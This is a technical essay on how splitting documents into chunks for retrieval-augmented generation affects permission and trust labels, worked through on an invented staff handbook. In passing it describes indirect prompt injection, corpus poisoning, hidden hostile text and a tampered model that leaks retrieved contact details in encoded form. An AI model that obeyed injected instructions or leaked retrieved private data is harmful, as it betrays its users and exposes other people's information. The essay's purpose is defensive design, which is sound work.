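# Chunking as a security decision in retrieval systems

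## How retrieval systems split documents and what the split can break

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant text from a collection of documents and places it in a language model's prompt, and the model answers from that text. Facebook's AI research group introduced the method in 2020, and organisations now use it for question answering, document assistance and knowledge management.

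Retrieval systems rarely put a long document into the prompt whole. They split it beforehand into chunks, which are the units they index, search and pass to the model. Engineers usually choose where to split based on answer quality and cost. The choice also affects security, because the model receives all the text in a retrieved chunk. A chunk with a holiday rule may also contain someone's salary, and a chunk with company policy may also contain a stranger's e-mail.

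### From file to answer

A parser first extracts plain text from a PDF, a web page or an e-mail, keeping the headings and tables if it can. The extracted text may include passages that no human reader of the file would notice. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a toolkit called PhantomText that hides hostile text in this loading step. A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, usually measuring their length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Microsoft's guidance for Azure AI Search estimates a token at about four characters.

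An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and the system stores these lists in an index with a pointer back to the source document. When somebody asks a question, the same model embeds the question, and the system looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering*, also use. Written out number by number, it is

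$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ is the i-th number in the question's embedding, $b_i$ is the i-th number in the chunk's, and θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The score is 1 when the two point the same way and drops as they diverge. In an example from OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the lunar landing of July 1969, with which it shares no words, and 28% against a sentence about eating a moon cake.

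The system keeps the k best-scoring chunks, known as the top-k. OpenAI returns up to ten by default. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) gave its model five, within a limit of 4,000 tokens. Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the candidates. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that reading the two together catches details that a single vector loses, such as negation, but takes a full model run per candidate, so systems reserve it for a shortlist. Finally, the system pastes the remaining chunks and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

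After the split, every step of this basic pipeline treats each chunk as a single unit. The retriever cannot fetch only the harmless half of a chunk, and a reranker can move a chunk down the list but cannot trim it. So an engineer decides, before anyone asks a question, which sentences will reach the model together. This decision can be hard to change. Amazon Web Services warns users of its Bedrock knowledge bases that they cannot change the chunking strategy after connecting a data source.

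### Where splitters cut

Fixed-size splitting cuts a document after a set number of tokens, such as 512, even if the cut falls mid-sentence. To reduce the damage, engineers let each chunk repeat the end of the previous one. The length of the repeated text is called the overlap. With a chunk size of L tokens and an overlap of o tokens, a new chunk starts every L − o tokens.

Other splitters use the breaks that a text already has. A sentence splitter fills each chunk with whole sentences up to the size limit. A recursive splitter works down a list of separators, cutting first at section breaks, then cutting any piece that is still too long at paragraph breaks, and then at sentence ends. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) calls recursive splitting the usual baseline for RAG applications. Structure-based splitters rely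 on headings, pages or markup. According to AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, the Bedrock splitter does not merge parsed text across a page or section boundary, even when the size limit would allow it. An auditor should want this property, since permitted readers will often change where a new section begins. Splitters that combine short sections up to the size limit lack it.

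Semantic splitting uses sentence embeddings to decide where to cut. In the AWS version, the splitter groups each sentence with its neighbours (one on each side, at the setting the guide describes), embeds the groups, measures how far each differs from the next, and cuts where the difference passes a chosen percentile. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, instead merged adjacent sentences whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.5, until the chunk reached its target size. Both procedures respond to changes of topic, which may not coincide with changes of reader or author. If a supplier writes about expenses in the vocabulary of an expenses policy, nothing in the topic would make a semantic splitter cut between the supplier's text and the policy. This follows from how the procedures work, though how often it happens depends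 on the files.

More complex splitting methods don't improve ordinary retrieval much either. Śmigielski and colleagues tested eight methods on eleven question-answering collections. Fixed-size splitting put a relevant chunk among the first five results for 87.7% of questions on average, compared with 89.4% for a recursive semantic splitter. On GutenQA, a set of questions about books, the fixed-size splitter finished in under a second and the recursive semantic splitter took 11 minutes, while a method that uses a language model to place the cuts had not finished after 48 hours. The gap was wider in the share of relevant material found in the first ten results (44.8% against 53.8%), but those figures are hard to compare because chunk sizes varied freely between methods.

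Published chunk sizes and overlaps vary widely. The last column below is calculated with a formula from Bennani and Moslonka, in which overlapping a fraction r of each chunk multiplies the number of chunks by 1/(1 − r).

| Setting | Chunk size (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Chunks, relative to no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 800 | 400 | 2.00 |
| Microsoft, suggested start | 512 | 128 | 1.33 |
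| Śmigielski and colleagues, fixed-size test | 512 | 50 | 1.11 |
| AWS, default | 300 | 60 | 1.25 |
| Bennani and Moslonka, advice | 150–300 | 0 | 1.00 |

Microsoft split a NASA e-book into chunks of up to 1,000 characters and got 172 chunks without overlap, and 216 when each chunk repeated 200 characters of the previous one. The number of chunks grew by a factor of 1.26, close to the formula's 1.25.

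Chunk sizes can be compared only after checking their units. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) uses chunks of 150 words with a 15-word overlap. *Breaking It Down* (2025) reports 1,000-token chunks with a 200-token overlap for a method it calls character chunking, and describes groups of three sentences as roughly the same size. Three ordinary English sentences are far shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the 1,000 is probably a count of characters, which would make the chunks about 250 tokens long.

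The sources also disagree about whether chunks should overlap. Microsoft recommends 25% as a starting point, but gives 10–15% in an earlier table on the same page. Bennani and Moslonka recommend no overlap because they found no measurable gain from it. They tested chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, with overlaps of 0 or 20%, on short-answer questions over Wikipedia. Sentence splitting did as well as semantic splitting until the model received more than about 5,000 tokens of context, and splitting by token count did worse. Of the sources here, their study compares chunk size and overlap most carefully, but it used one retriever, no reranker and a collection without secrets.

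### Two kinds of boundary

*Adaptive Chunking* (2026) proposes five measures of a good chunk: References Completeness, Intrachunk Cohesion, Document Contextual Coherence, Block Integrity and Size Compliance. These measures cover how well a chunk reads and how long it is, so a chunk could score perfectly on all five and still join two texts that the system's owner needs to keep apart.

One reason to keep texts apart is secrecy. A permission boundary separates texts that different people may read. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as stored content under a disclosure policy. The system may use this content to support an answer but must not reveal more of it than the policy permits. They define disclosure as the release or reconstruction of protected knowledge beyond those limits.

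The other reason is reliability. A trust boundary separates text whose author the system relies on from text that an outsider could have written. Text from outside the boundary may be public and harmless, but it may also be false or written to manipulate the model.

Computer security has long distinguished confidentiality from integrity. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reduces them to two questions about any piece of data: "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" The answers vary independently. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a corporate database, which is confidential and trusted, and the public web, which is public and untrusted. A company's published price list, by contrast, is public and trusted, and a complaint that an outsider sends to HR is confidential and untrusted.

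A control that enforces one boundary may not enforce the other. A filter that removes text the user may not read will still let through a supplier's e-mail if all staff may read it. A filter that removes text by outsiders will still let through the pay table, because the company wrote it. A chunk that contains text from both sides of either boundary is a mixed chunk, and it is worth recording which boundary it crosses.

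Two attacks exploit the trust boundary. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent e-mails about a project, one of which tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a searchable collection to change the system's answers. The added text need not contain an instruction; it could simply state a wrong bank account number. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned text must both resemble the target question closely enough to enter the top-k and, once in the prompt, mislead the model into giving the answer the attacker wants. Splitting affects both conditions, because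 it determines what text shares an embedding with the planted words and what text appears beside them in the prompt.

Researchers have studied both attacks extensively. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community body, ranks prompt injection first and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth in its 2026 list of risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Much less research covers defences early in the pipeline. Of the 64 papers that Xu and colleagues class as mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks that start by planting material before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 papers they class as mainly about defences focus on that stage, which is where splitting happens. These counts of papers are weak evidence of how often real attackers take this route.

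### An example document

A single invented file makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose a company keeps a staff handbook of 2,000 tokens with these contents:

| Tokens | Content | Who may read it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–900 | Leave policy | All staff | The company |
| 901–1,100 | Pay table | HR only | The company |
| 1,101–1,600 | Expenses policy | All staff | The company |
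| 1,601–2,000 | E-mail from a supplier, pasted in by an employee | All staff | An outsider |

The file has permission boundaries on either side of the pay table and a trust boundary after token 1,600. Inside the expenses policy, the 81 tokens from 1,490 to 1,570 contain a rule followed by its exception. The rule allows staff to pay supplier invoices under £500 without prior approval. The exception is that if an invoice gives new bank details, finance must confirm them by telephone before staff pay it. Someone who reads the rule without the exception could pay a fraudulent invoice.

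### The chance that a passage stays whole

The probability that a fixed-size splitter keeps those 81 tokens in one piece depends on the passage length s, the chunk size L and the overlap o, all measured in tokens. In a long document, a new chunk begins every L − o tokens. Let r be the distance from the last chunk start at or before the passage to the passage's first token. If the passage is equally likely to begin anywhere, r is equally likely to take any of the L − o values from 0 to L − o − 1.

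The chunk that starts latest also reaches furthest, so if the passage does not fit in that chunk, it fits in none. It fits when r + s ≤ L, that is, when r is between 0 and L − s. Those are L − s + 1 favourable values, and the chance that the passage lies whole in at least one chunk is therefore

$$P=\min\left(1,\ \frac{L-s+1}{L-o}\right)$$

for any passage no longer than a chunk. A longer passage has no chance at all.

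Without overlap, 512-token chunks keep an 81-token passage whole 84% of the time (432/512), and 128-token chunks do so 38% of the time (48/128). An overlap of 64 tokens raises these figures to 96% (432/448) and 75% (48/64). The smaller chunks split the passage more often because it fills most of a 128-token chunk, leaving few starting positions from which it fits.

A passage is certain to survive whole in at least one chunk, whatever the chunk size, only if it is at most one token longer than the overlap (o ≥ s − 1). The 81-token passage here therefore needs an overlap of at least 80 tokens. This limit qualifies a common description of overlap, given by Shah and colleagues, that a sliding window keeps a sentence that straddles a cut accessible in at least one chunk. If the published settings are treated as plain fixed-size cuts, the 81-token passage always survives at OpenAI's defaults and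 Microsoft's starting values, 94% of the time at the setting Śmigielski and colleagues tested, and 92% of the time at the AWS default.

The formula describes cuts made without regard to the text. A sentence splitter never breaks a sentence shorter than its limit, but it can still separate a rule from an exception in the next sentence. This is probably why the arithmetic and Bennani and Moslonka's experiment lead to different conclusions about overlap. They attribute their null result to their pipeline's sentence-aware splitting, and a short factual answer usually fits in one sentence. Their questions did not test the harder case of a policy whose meaning depends on two or three consecutive sentences.

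When the passage's position in a file is known, an auditor can check directly whether chunking splits it instead of estimating the probability. In the example handbook, 512-token chunks without overlap split the passage after token 1,536, leaving 47 tokens on one side and 34 on the other. Chunks of 128 tokens split it in the same place. With an overlap of 64 tokens, the whole passage fits in one chunk at either size. The 512-token chunk covers tokens 1,345 to 1,856, and the 128-token chunk covers tokens 1,473 to 1,600. The larger chunk also includes 256 tokens of the supplier's e-mail.

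### What the cut changes

Splitting the handbook every 512 tokens, without overlap, gives four chunks:

1. Tokens 1–512, all leave policy.
2. Tokens 513–1,024, with 388 tokens of leave policy and 124 of the pay table.
3. Tokens 1,025–1,536, with 76 tokens of the pay table and 436 of the expenses policy.
4. Tokens 1,537–2,000, with 64 tokens of the expenses policy and 400 of the supplier's e-mail.

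The split changes which text is disclosed together. If an employee asks how many days of leave carry over to next year, the system may retrieve the second chunk, which puts 124 tokens of salary data in the prompt along with the answer. This can happen without an attacker or any wrongdoing by the employee. Even if the model doesn't repeat a salary, the data is already in the prompt, where the employee's questions can reach it.

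The split also changes how a model understands the text. The third chunk contains the permission to pay small invoices but ends partway through the exception. A model that receives only this chunk can quote the company's handbook accurately and still give dangerous advice. Berdyugina and colleagues point to a related problem, broken references. A sentence that begins "this does not apply" means little when the sentence before it is in another chunk. Some systems try to repair such losses by adding context to each chunk or by embedding the whole document before dividing it (late chunking).

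The split also affects which text is retrieved, because each chunk has only one embedding. The end of the exception now shares a chunk with an e-mail more than six times as long as the policy text in that chunk, so the embedding mostly represents the e-mail, and a question about invoices may never retrieve the missing clause. This weakening of a signal by surrounding text is called dilution. Śmigielski and colleagues explain that irrelevant content dominates the chunk's vector and makes it match the question less closely. In an experiment by Bennani and Moslonka, the model also declined to answer more often as chunk size grew, which they attribute to fewer distinct passages fitting in the same space.

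Last, the split determines which source labels survive. A source label records where a chunk's text came from and who may read it. If a system allows only one label per chunk, no label is right for the fourth chunk: "company policy" would make the supplier's words seem trustworthy, and "outside e-mail" would make the company's seem untrustworthy. File-level labels are coarser still, and OpenAI attaches the attributes used by its search filters to files. A wrong label also weakens stronger defences that rely on it later. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that checks labels before it takes any consequential action. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection attack in their benchmark, but practical attacks succeeded again when the policy checks were switched off. FIDES could not give the same protection against the fourth chunk if the supplier's e-mail reached it labelled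 "company policy".

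## Keeping permissions and source labels attached to chunks

No single label is accurate for the mixed chunks in the example handbook. An engineer can avoid mixed chunks by first splitting the document wherever the permitted readers or the author change, then splitting the resulting sections by size.

The system has to store permissions and source next to each embedding, because the embedding can't substitute for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and governance in AI agents, points out that an embedding holds no information about who may read a text, when it expired or what it replaced. For example, a public salary survey and a company's own pay table might have very similar embeddings. Someone has to establish the permissions and source before the splitter runs.

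### Cutting at label changes first

The order of the steps matters, because a size cut made too early produces mixed chunks that later steps can only patch up.

1. Parse the file into small elements, such as paragraphs, table rows, comments and quoted messages, and record who may read each one and who wrote it.
2. Go through the elements in order and cut wherever the readers or the author differ from those of the element before.
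3. Run the ordinary splitter inside each resulting part. Turn off any option that merges short parts, and don't let an overlap run from one part into the next.
4. Copy the part's label to every chunk that comes from it.
5. Refuse to index a chunk that has no label.

The first step takes most of the work. Some formats help because e-mails include the sender's name and word processors usually record who wrote a comment. But if somebody typed the pay table into the handbook, nothing in the file marks it as restricted. Someone who knows the document then has to mark the table or, better, move it to a separate file with its own permissions.

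Software can also guess labels from the text, though less reliably. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG protection, reports that ARBITER, an AI filter that enforces role-based access, reached an F1 score of 0.89 over 389 queries, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. A simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. ARBITER filtered answers to queries and did not look for boundaries inside files, so its score is only weak evidence of how well automatic labelling would work.

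The overlap in the third step is easy to miss. If a 64-token overlap ignored labels, the first chunk of the expenses policy would begin with the last 64 tokens of the pay table.

Each chunk needs at least five fields. For the chunk that holds the supplier's e-mail, they might look like this:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Staff handbook | Finding every chunk when the document changes or disappears |
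| Section | Supplier e-mail | Giving parts of one file different permissions |
| Author or channel | Supplier, by e-mail | Deciding how far to trust the text |
| Readers | All staff | Deciding who may retrieve the text |
| Version | Third edition | Spotting text or permissions that are out of date |

The author here is the supplier, even though an employee pasted the e-mail into the file. The employee's name is worth recording too, but trust should depend on who wrote the words. If the author is unknown, the next best evidence is the channel, such as a public web form or the HR system.

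*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on removing poisoned text from a continuously growing collection, keeps a longer record for each embedding. The record includes the document, the source and its version, the batch in which the text arrived, the embedding model's version and the chunk's parent. If an operator learns that a supplier's account was compromised, these fields make it possible to withdraw that supplier's text without rebuilding the index. The paper advises choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence justifies, since withdrawing too little leaves related text visible and withdrawing too much removes clean text. If the handbook had only one author field for the whole file, the operator would have to keep the supplier's e-mail or delete the leave policy with it.

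Deletion requests need the same record. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, explain that an erasure under India's data protection law must cover the document, its chunks, their embeddings, any cached answer that cites the document and any summary made from it. This requires a map from each person to the chunks about them, which they say most deployments do not keep.

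### The label for a mixed chunk

Sometimes text with different labels can't be split into separate chunks. A single sentence may quote a salary, or a company may have an old index that it can't rebuild yet. The chunk then needs the strictest secrecy label and the lowest trust label of any text it contains, so that its labels are safe for everything in it.

This rule comes from the lattice model of information flow, which Dorothy Denning published in 1976. In a lattice, any two labels have a unique least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Let a label be a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the text and t is 1 if the system's owner relies on the author and 0 if not. The label for a combination of two texts is

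$$(R_1,t_1)\sqcup(R_2,t_2)=\left(R_1\cap R_2,\ \min(t_1,t_2)\right)$$

Only people who may read both texts may read the combination, and the system relies on the combination only if it relies on both authors. The handbook's third chunk combines (HR, 1) with (all staff, 1), which gives (HR, 1). The fourth combines (all staff, 1) with (all staff, 0), which gives (all staff, 0). The order does not matter, so a program can work through a chunk one element at a time.

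When a chunk combines text with two different labels, the label it needs may be stricter than either. If a chunk contains one paragraph for HR and another for finance, only someone in both departments may read it, and there may be no such person. Adding text to a chunk can never relax its label, so large chunks from a document with mixed permissions tend to end up with labels that hardly anyone satisfies.

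The US government follows the same principle with classified documents. Under the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, staff mark each portion, ordinarily a paragraph, with its own classification and mark the whole document with the highest classification of any portion. A document with one Secret paragraph and one Confidential paragraph is Secret overall. For bulletin-board posts and blog entries, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) adds that each portion takes the highest classification of any information in it, which is the mixed-chunk rule applied to a paragraph.

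The marks also carry over to new documents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), someone who writes a document from classified sources must mark each portion of the new document. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, advises that staff may not use a portion as a source for a derived document if they can't mark it. A retrieval system that refuses to index unlabelled chunks applies the same policy.

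Portion marks, which classify each paragraph separately, let an official take an unclassified paragraph out of a Secret document. With only the overall mark, the official would have to treat every paragraph as Secret. A file-level label loses the same paragraph-level detail. The analogy is limited because classification levels follow a single ranking, while a company's reader groups overlap. The marks also cover only secrecy, so they don't show how to label text from an untrusted author.

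### What the rule costs in the handbook

The table shows the result of applying the strictest-label rule to the handbook, without overlap between chunks. The text the company wrote for all staff is the 1,400 tokens of leave and expenses policy. The third column shows how many of these tokens end up in HR-only chunks. The fourth shows how many lose their trusted label because they share a chunk with the supplier's e-mail.

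| Method | Mixed chunks | Policy tokens withheld from staff | Policy tokens marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 512 tokens | 3 of 4 | 824 | 64 |
| Every 128 tokens | 3 of 16 | 56 | 64 |
| Label changes first, then 512 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Label changes first, then 128 | 0 of 18 | 0 | 0 |

With 512-token chunks, the rule withholds 388 tokens of leave policy in the second chunk and 436 tokens of expenses policy in the third. That is 59% of the policy text, withheld to protect a 200-token pay table. More lenient alternatives are worse. Labelling each chunk by its longest passage, for example, would give all staff both chunks, including the entire pay table.

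Part of the difference between 824 and 56 is luck. Suppose a restricted passage starts at a random point in a long document that staff may otherwise read, and the splitter cuts every L tokens. In the chunk where the passage begins, the number of ordinary tokens before it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to L − 1, so it averages (L − 1)/2. The number of ordinary tokens after the passage, in the chunk where it ends, has the same average. The rule therefore withholds an average of L − 1 ordinary tokens for each restricted passage, whatever the passage's length. That is 511 tokens for 512-token chunks and 127 for 128-token chunks. In the handbook, the rule withheld more than the average at the larger chunk size and less at the smaller.

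Smaller chunks reduce the amount of text withheld, but they can still mix text with different labels. Without overlap, each label change can fall inside at most one chunk, so the number of mixed chunks never exceeds the number of label changes. The handbook has three label changes and three mixed chunks at both chunk sizes. With overlap, a label change can fall inside more than one chunk.

Cutting the text at label changes before cutting it by size removes the problem and adds at most one chunk per change. The handbook goes from four chunks to five at the larger size and from 16 to 18 at the smaller. This method can also leave tiny chunks. The 900-token leave policy fills seven 128-token chunks with four tokens left over, so it makes sense to divide it into eight chunks of 112 or 113 tokens instead. The method doesn't limit disclosure among texts that share a label, such as two employees'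 lines in the same pay table.

Withholding too much also does harm. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which proposes a component that decides what an assistant may fetch, counts blocking a permitted flow of information as a violation, just as it does allowing a forbidden one. In the handbook split at 512 tokens, the invoice rule ends up in an HR-only chunk and the end of its exception in an untrusted one, so an employee who asks about a supplier's new bank details would get neither as company policy. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a similar failure at an insurer, where the access filter could withhold an exclusion clause and the model would answer faithfully from the remaining text. They classify this as a retrieval failure and warn that calling it hallucination leads engineers to fix the wrong component.

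### How labels go missing

These calculations assume that every element had the right label when the splitter ran, but labels can already be wrong by then for several reasons. The accounts of parsing and deduplication below are inferred from how such software works, so they don't show how often these failures happen.

A parser may turn an e-mail and its attachment into one stretch of text under the sender's name. If a manager replies to a supplier and leaves the supplier's message quoted below, a parser that records one author per e-mail attributes both texts to the manager. The same problem occurs when a parser moves an outside reviewer's comments into the body of a draft. To keep the labels, the parser must output each quoted message, attachment and comment as a separate element. If it can't tell who wrote something, the safe label is "untrusted". For secrecy labels, the US rules for contractors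 in the eCFR give an e-mail with no classified text of its own the highest classification of its attachment.

Even a perfect parser doesn't help if the system stores permissions only by file. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) reports that RAG systems commonly filter by document-level access data. It contrasts this with queries over structured business data, where a system can check permissions separately for each customer record, business area and field, and mask the fields that a user may not see. With a single label for the whole handbook, its owner must choose either "all staff", which exposes the 200 tokens of pay data, or "HR only", which also hides the 1,400 tokens of policy and the supplier's e-mail.

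Companies keep many copies of the same text, and an index that removes duplicates may store only one. If the leave policy also appears in a confidential HR manual, and the index keeps that copy with its HR-only label, staff lose access to the leave policy. Applying the strictest label makes sense when a chunk combines different texts, but when the copies are identical, anyone who may read one of them may read the words. A better design stores one embedding with a list of copies, each with its own label, and returns a copy that the user may read. This also keeps the name of the HR manual out of the citation. The design is safe only for exact duplicates, because two payment instructions may differ only in the account number, and an attacker may have written one of them.

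When a system copies a file's reader list onto its chunks, the copy can go out of date. If HR later withdraws the file from general staff, the chunks keep the label "all staff" until the next refresh. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured the equivalent delay for content. Its system polled the source every two seconds, and new text took 911 milliseconds on average to reach the index, and about two seconds at most. The average was roughly half the polling interval, as expected when changes arrive at random times. By the same arithmetic, a connector that refreshes permissions once a night would leave a withdrawn permission in force for 12 hours on average.

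*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) found a much shorter gap, 3.54 milliseconds on average, between updating a chunk's metadata and updating its embedding when the two were stored in separate systems. A database that updated both in one transaction had no gap. Neither measurement involved permission changes, and in practice the refresh schedule will probably matter far more than a gap of a few milliseconds.

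Copying less permission data into chunks leaves less to update when permissions change. If a chunk stores the name of a group, such as "HR", and the system looks up the group's members when a question arrives, nobody has to relabel chunks when an employee leaves HR. A system can also store only a document identifier and check permissions with a separate service at query time. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source service of this kind, describes two ways to do this. The system can check each candidate document against the user's permissions, or fetch the list of documents the user may read and keep only the candidates on it. Both methods avoid a stale copy of the permissions, but they grant or deny access to whole documents. To restrict the handbook's pay table separately, the engineer would need to register it as its own object.

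Withdrawing a permission is more urgent than granting one, since a late grant only delays someone's access. The withdrawal also has to stay in effect through maintenance. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* notes that a chunk hidden from searches may remain in storage, snapshots and exports. Operators therefore have to keep the record of the withdrawal for as long as any copy exists, and apply it whenever they restore or rebuild the index. The same applies after an engineer re-splits a document to remove mixed chunks, because the old chunks are still in the backups. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes work by Chakraborttii and colleagues showing that embeddings marked as deleted can stay in a common type of index, and that an attacker can partly reconstruct text from them until someone rebuilds the index.

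A cached answer is also a copy, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that reusing one user's answer for another user's similar question can disclose a claim number to the wrong employee. They recommend dividing the cache by access class, keeping personal data out of it, and discarding an answer when a document it cites changes. The lattice rule also supports restricting cached answers, since an answer drawn from several chunks should carry the strictest of their labels.

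### Three places to enforce a label

A permission label protects a chunk only if a program checks it against the access rights of the person asking. An instruction in the model's prompt is not an adequate check. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They observe that a user can get an agent to ignore such an instruction, and recommend limiting the query to what the user may read and filtering the results before they reach the model.

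Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, start from the same assumption, that a model may leak anything in its context. For a user u and a question q, they require the system to return only

$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \text{ and }\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

where D is the collection, θ is a relevance threshold and P is the access policy. The second condition needs a single answer for each item d. A mixed chunk has no single right answer, and this is why no filter can fully make up for a bad cut.

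Darapaneni and colleagues compare three ways to apply the policy. The table combines their comparison with the failures that follow from each design.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata filtering: the search considers only chunks whose label admits the user | Restricted chunks never enter the ranking | A policy change can mean relabelling many chunks; complex policies are hard to express | A label is wrong or stale, or the application omits the filter |
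| Separate indexes: each reader group has its own | A search cannot reach another group's index | Duplicate storage, more indexes to run, and results to merge | Text goes into the wrong index |
| Filtering after retrieval: the search ranks everything, then a program removes what the user may not read | Restricted chunks do not reach the model, if the filter works | Restricted chunks can crowd out readable ones | One missed check puts restricted text in the prompt |

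They consider metadata filtering adequate for regulated data if the organisation can vouch for the labels. They consider separate indexes strong enough for the most sensitive classes, and filtering after retrieval insufficient on its own. Their example uses metadata filtering for most text, a second filter after retrieval, and a separate index for restricted material.

Arceo and Narsing tested access checks on 300 synthetic documents belonging to three departments, using 300 queries in which a user from one department looked for another's documents. Without checks, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one chunk the user wasn't allowed to see. With checks before the search and on each returned chunk, none did. The checks also blocked all 90 prompts designed to make the system reveal more, 62–80% of which succeeded without them. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while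 the model took three to seven seconds to answer through an outside provider. These results depend on conditions that many companies can't meet. Each document was only about 512 tokens long and had a single owner whose label never changed, so the test didn't include mixed documents or stale permissions.

#### Filtering during the search or after it

Arceo and Narsing also tested filtering after retrieval on collections of increasing size. The filter let no restricted text through, but users got less of the text they needed. Recall@5, the share of relevant, permitted chunks that appear among the first five results, fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed, but chunks from other departments filled more of those places as the collection grew. The paper recommends databases that avoid this loss by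 applying the filter during the search.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no such loss in its tests of memory for AI agents, where filtering after retrieval recovered exactly as much permitted material as checking permissions before ranking. The paper explains that each test had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the filter's list of 20 candidates. Both results fit a simple calculation. If a user may read a fraction p of the collection, and permission is unrelated to relevance, a search must fetch about k/p candidates to get k readable ones. For five results, that means 10 candidates for someone who may read half the collection and 500 for someone who may read 1%.

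The sources seem to disagree about whether filtering after retrieval is secure. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a finding by Namboothiri that this approach exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries, while Arceo and Narsing measured no leakage. Namboothiri probably counted when the search returned its candidates, and Arceo and Narsing after the filter had removed the forbidden ones. The difference matters if a reranker, a log or an outside service receives the candidates before the filter does.

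Late filtering can also reveal information about restricted content without releasing any text. *Privacy Conductor* notes that when a system ranks sensitive content before checking permissions, the order of the results may carry information. The number of results can also reveal information, since a user who asks for ten and receives seven may infer that three restricted chunks matched. The paper's design finds the identifiers of candidate documents, checks their labels, and only then fetches the permitted content. Systems that add neighbouring text after retrieval need to repeat the check on that text.

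#### Separate indexes and database rules

Separate indexes offer the strongest isolation, but they don't suit people who belong to several groups. Ten groups can form 1,023 combinations of readers. No company would use them all, but each combination in use needs either its own index or copies of the text in several indexes. Separation can also hurt retrieval. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, checking permissions before ranking one shared store gave a Recall@5 0.233 higher than using a separate store for each session. That experiment divided an agent's memories by session, which is a finer division than most companies would make between departments, so the loss for documents may be smaller.

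Metadata filtering avoids this duplication, but it depends on every query including the filter. *Beyond Similarity Search* simulated programming errors in an application that was supposed to add the filter, and two of 1,000 queries leaked another customer's data. No queries leaked data when the database enforced the access rule for every row. This result supports putting the check in the database, where it still applies if a programmer forgets the filter in a query. The 0.2% leak rate depends on which errors were simulated, so it isn't an estimate of how often real applications leak.

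All three patterns rely on correct labels, but there is little evidence about what happens to labels when a system splits documents. Xu and colleagues' survey lists four defences at the knowledge-base stage. These record where text came from or trace bad answers back to it, but the survey doesn't describe any of them as measuring label loss during splitting. The nearest result is from a study by Thornton, which *Protection Is Not One Event* also covers. It found that defences for a system combining vector search with a graph of linked documents remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the document labels were randomly wrong.

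Splitting errors occur where restricted and ordinary text meet, so a mixed chunk that wrongly gets the more permissive label always exposes restricted text. If the handbook is split into 128-token chunks, mislabeling two of the 16 would expose the entire pay table.

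## Choosing a chunk size when sensitive and ordinary text sit together

Permission labels can keep a text from people who aren't allowed to read it, but they don't help when a user is allowed to open a whole document that contains something private. For example, the minutes of a project meeting may mention a colleague's surgery, and a set-up guide may include a working password. An engineer can split a file where its permissions change, but files like these have the same permissions throughout.

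Disclosure can do harm even when the user has the right to open the file. Someone who asks the system for a deadline doesn't need the medical detail, and may forward the answer to people who can't open the minutes. The prompt may also go to an outside company that runs the model. Some systems search through a service account, a login that belongs to the software and can often read more than any single user. If the system checks only that account's permissions, any user's answers can include anything the account can read. Stored answers can also spread private text, as *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, warns.

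### How an ordinary question retrieves private text

*RAGLeak* (2026) gives an example using e-mails from Enron, the former energy company. A user asks for the dates of the PGA Tour Championship, a golf tournament, and the system retrieves an e-mail that contains the dates along with several e-mail addresses, a physical address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers. A normal model answers with only the dates, while the tampered model that the paper studies also leaks the rest of the e-mail in encoded form. The phone numbers reach the prompt even with the normal model.

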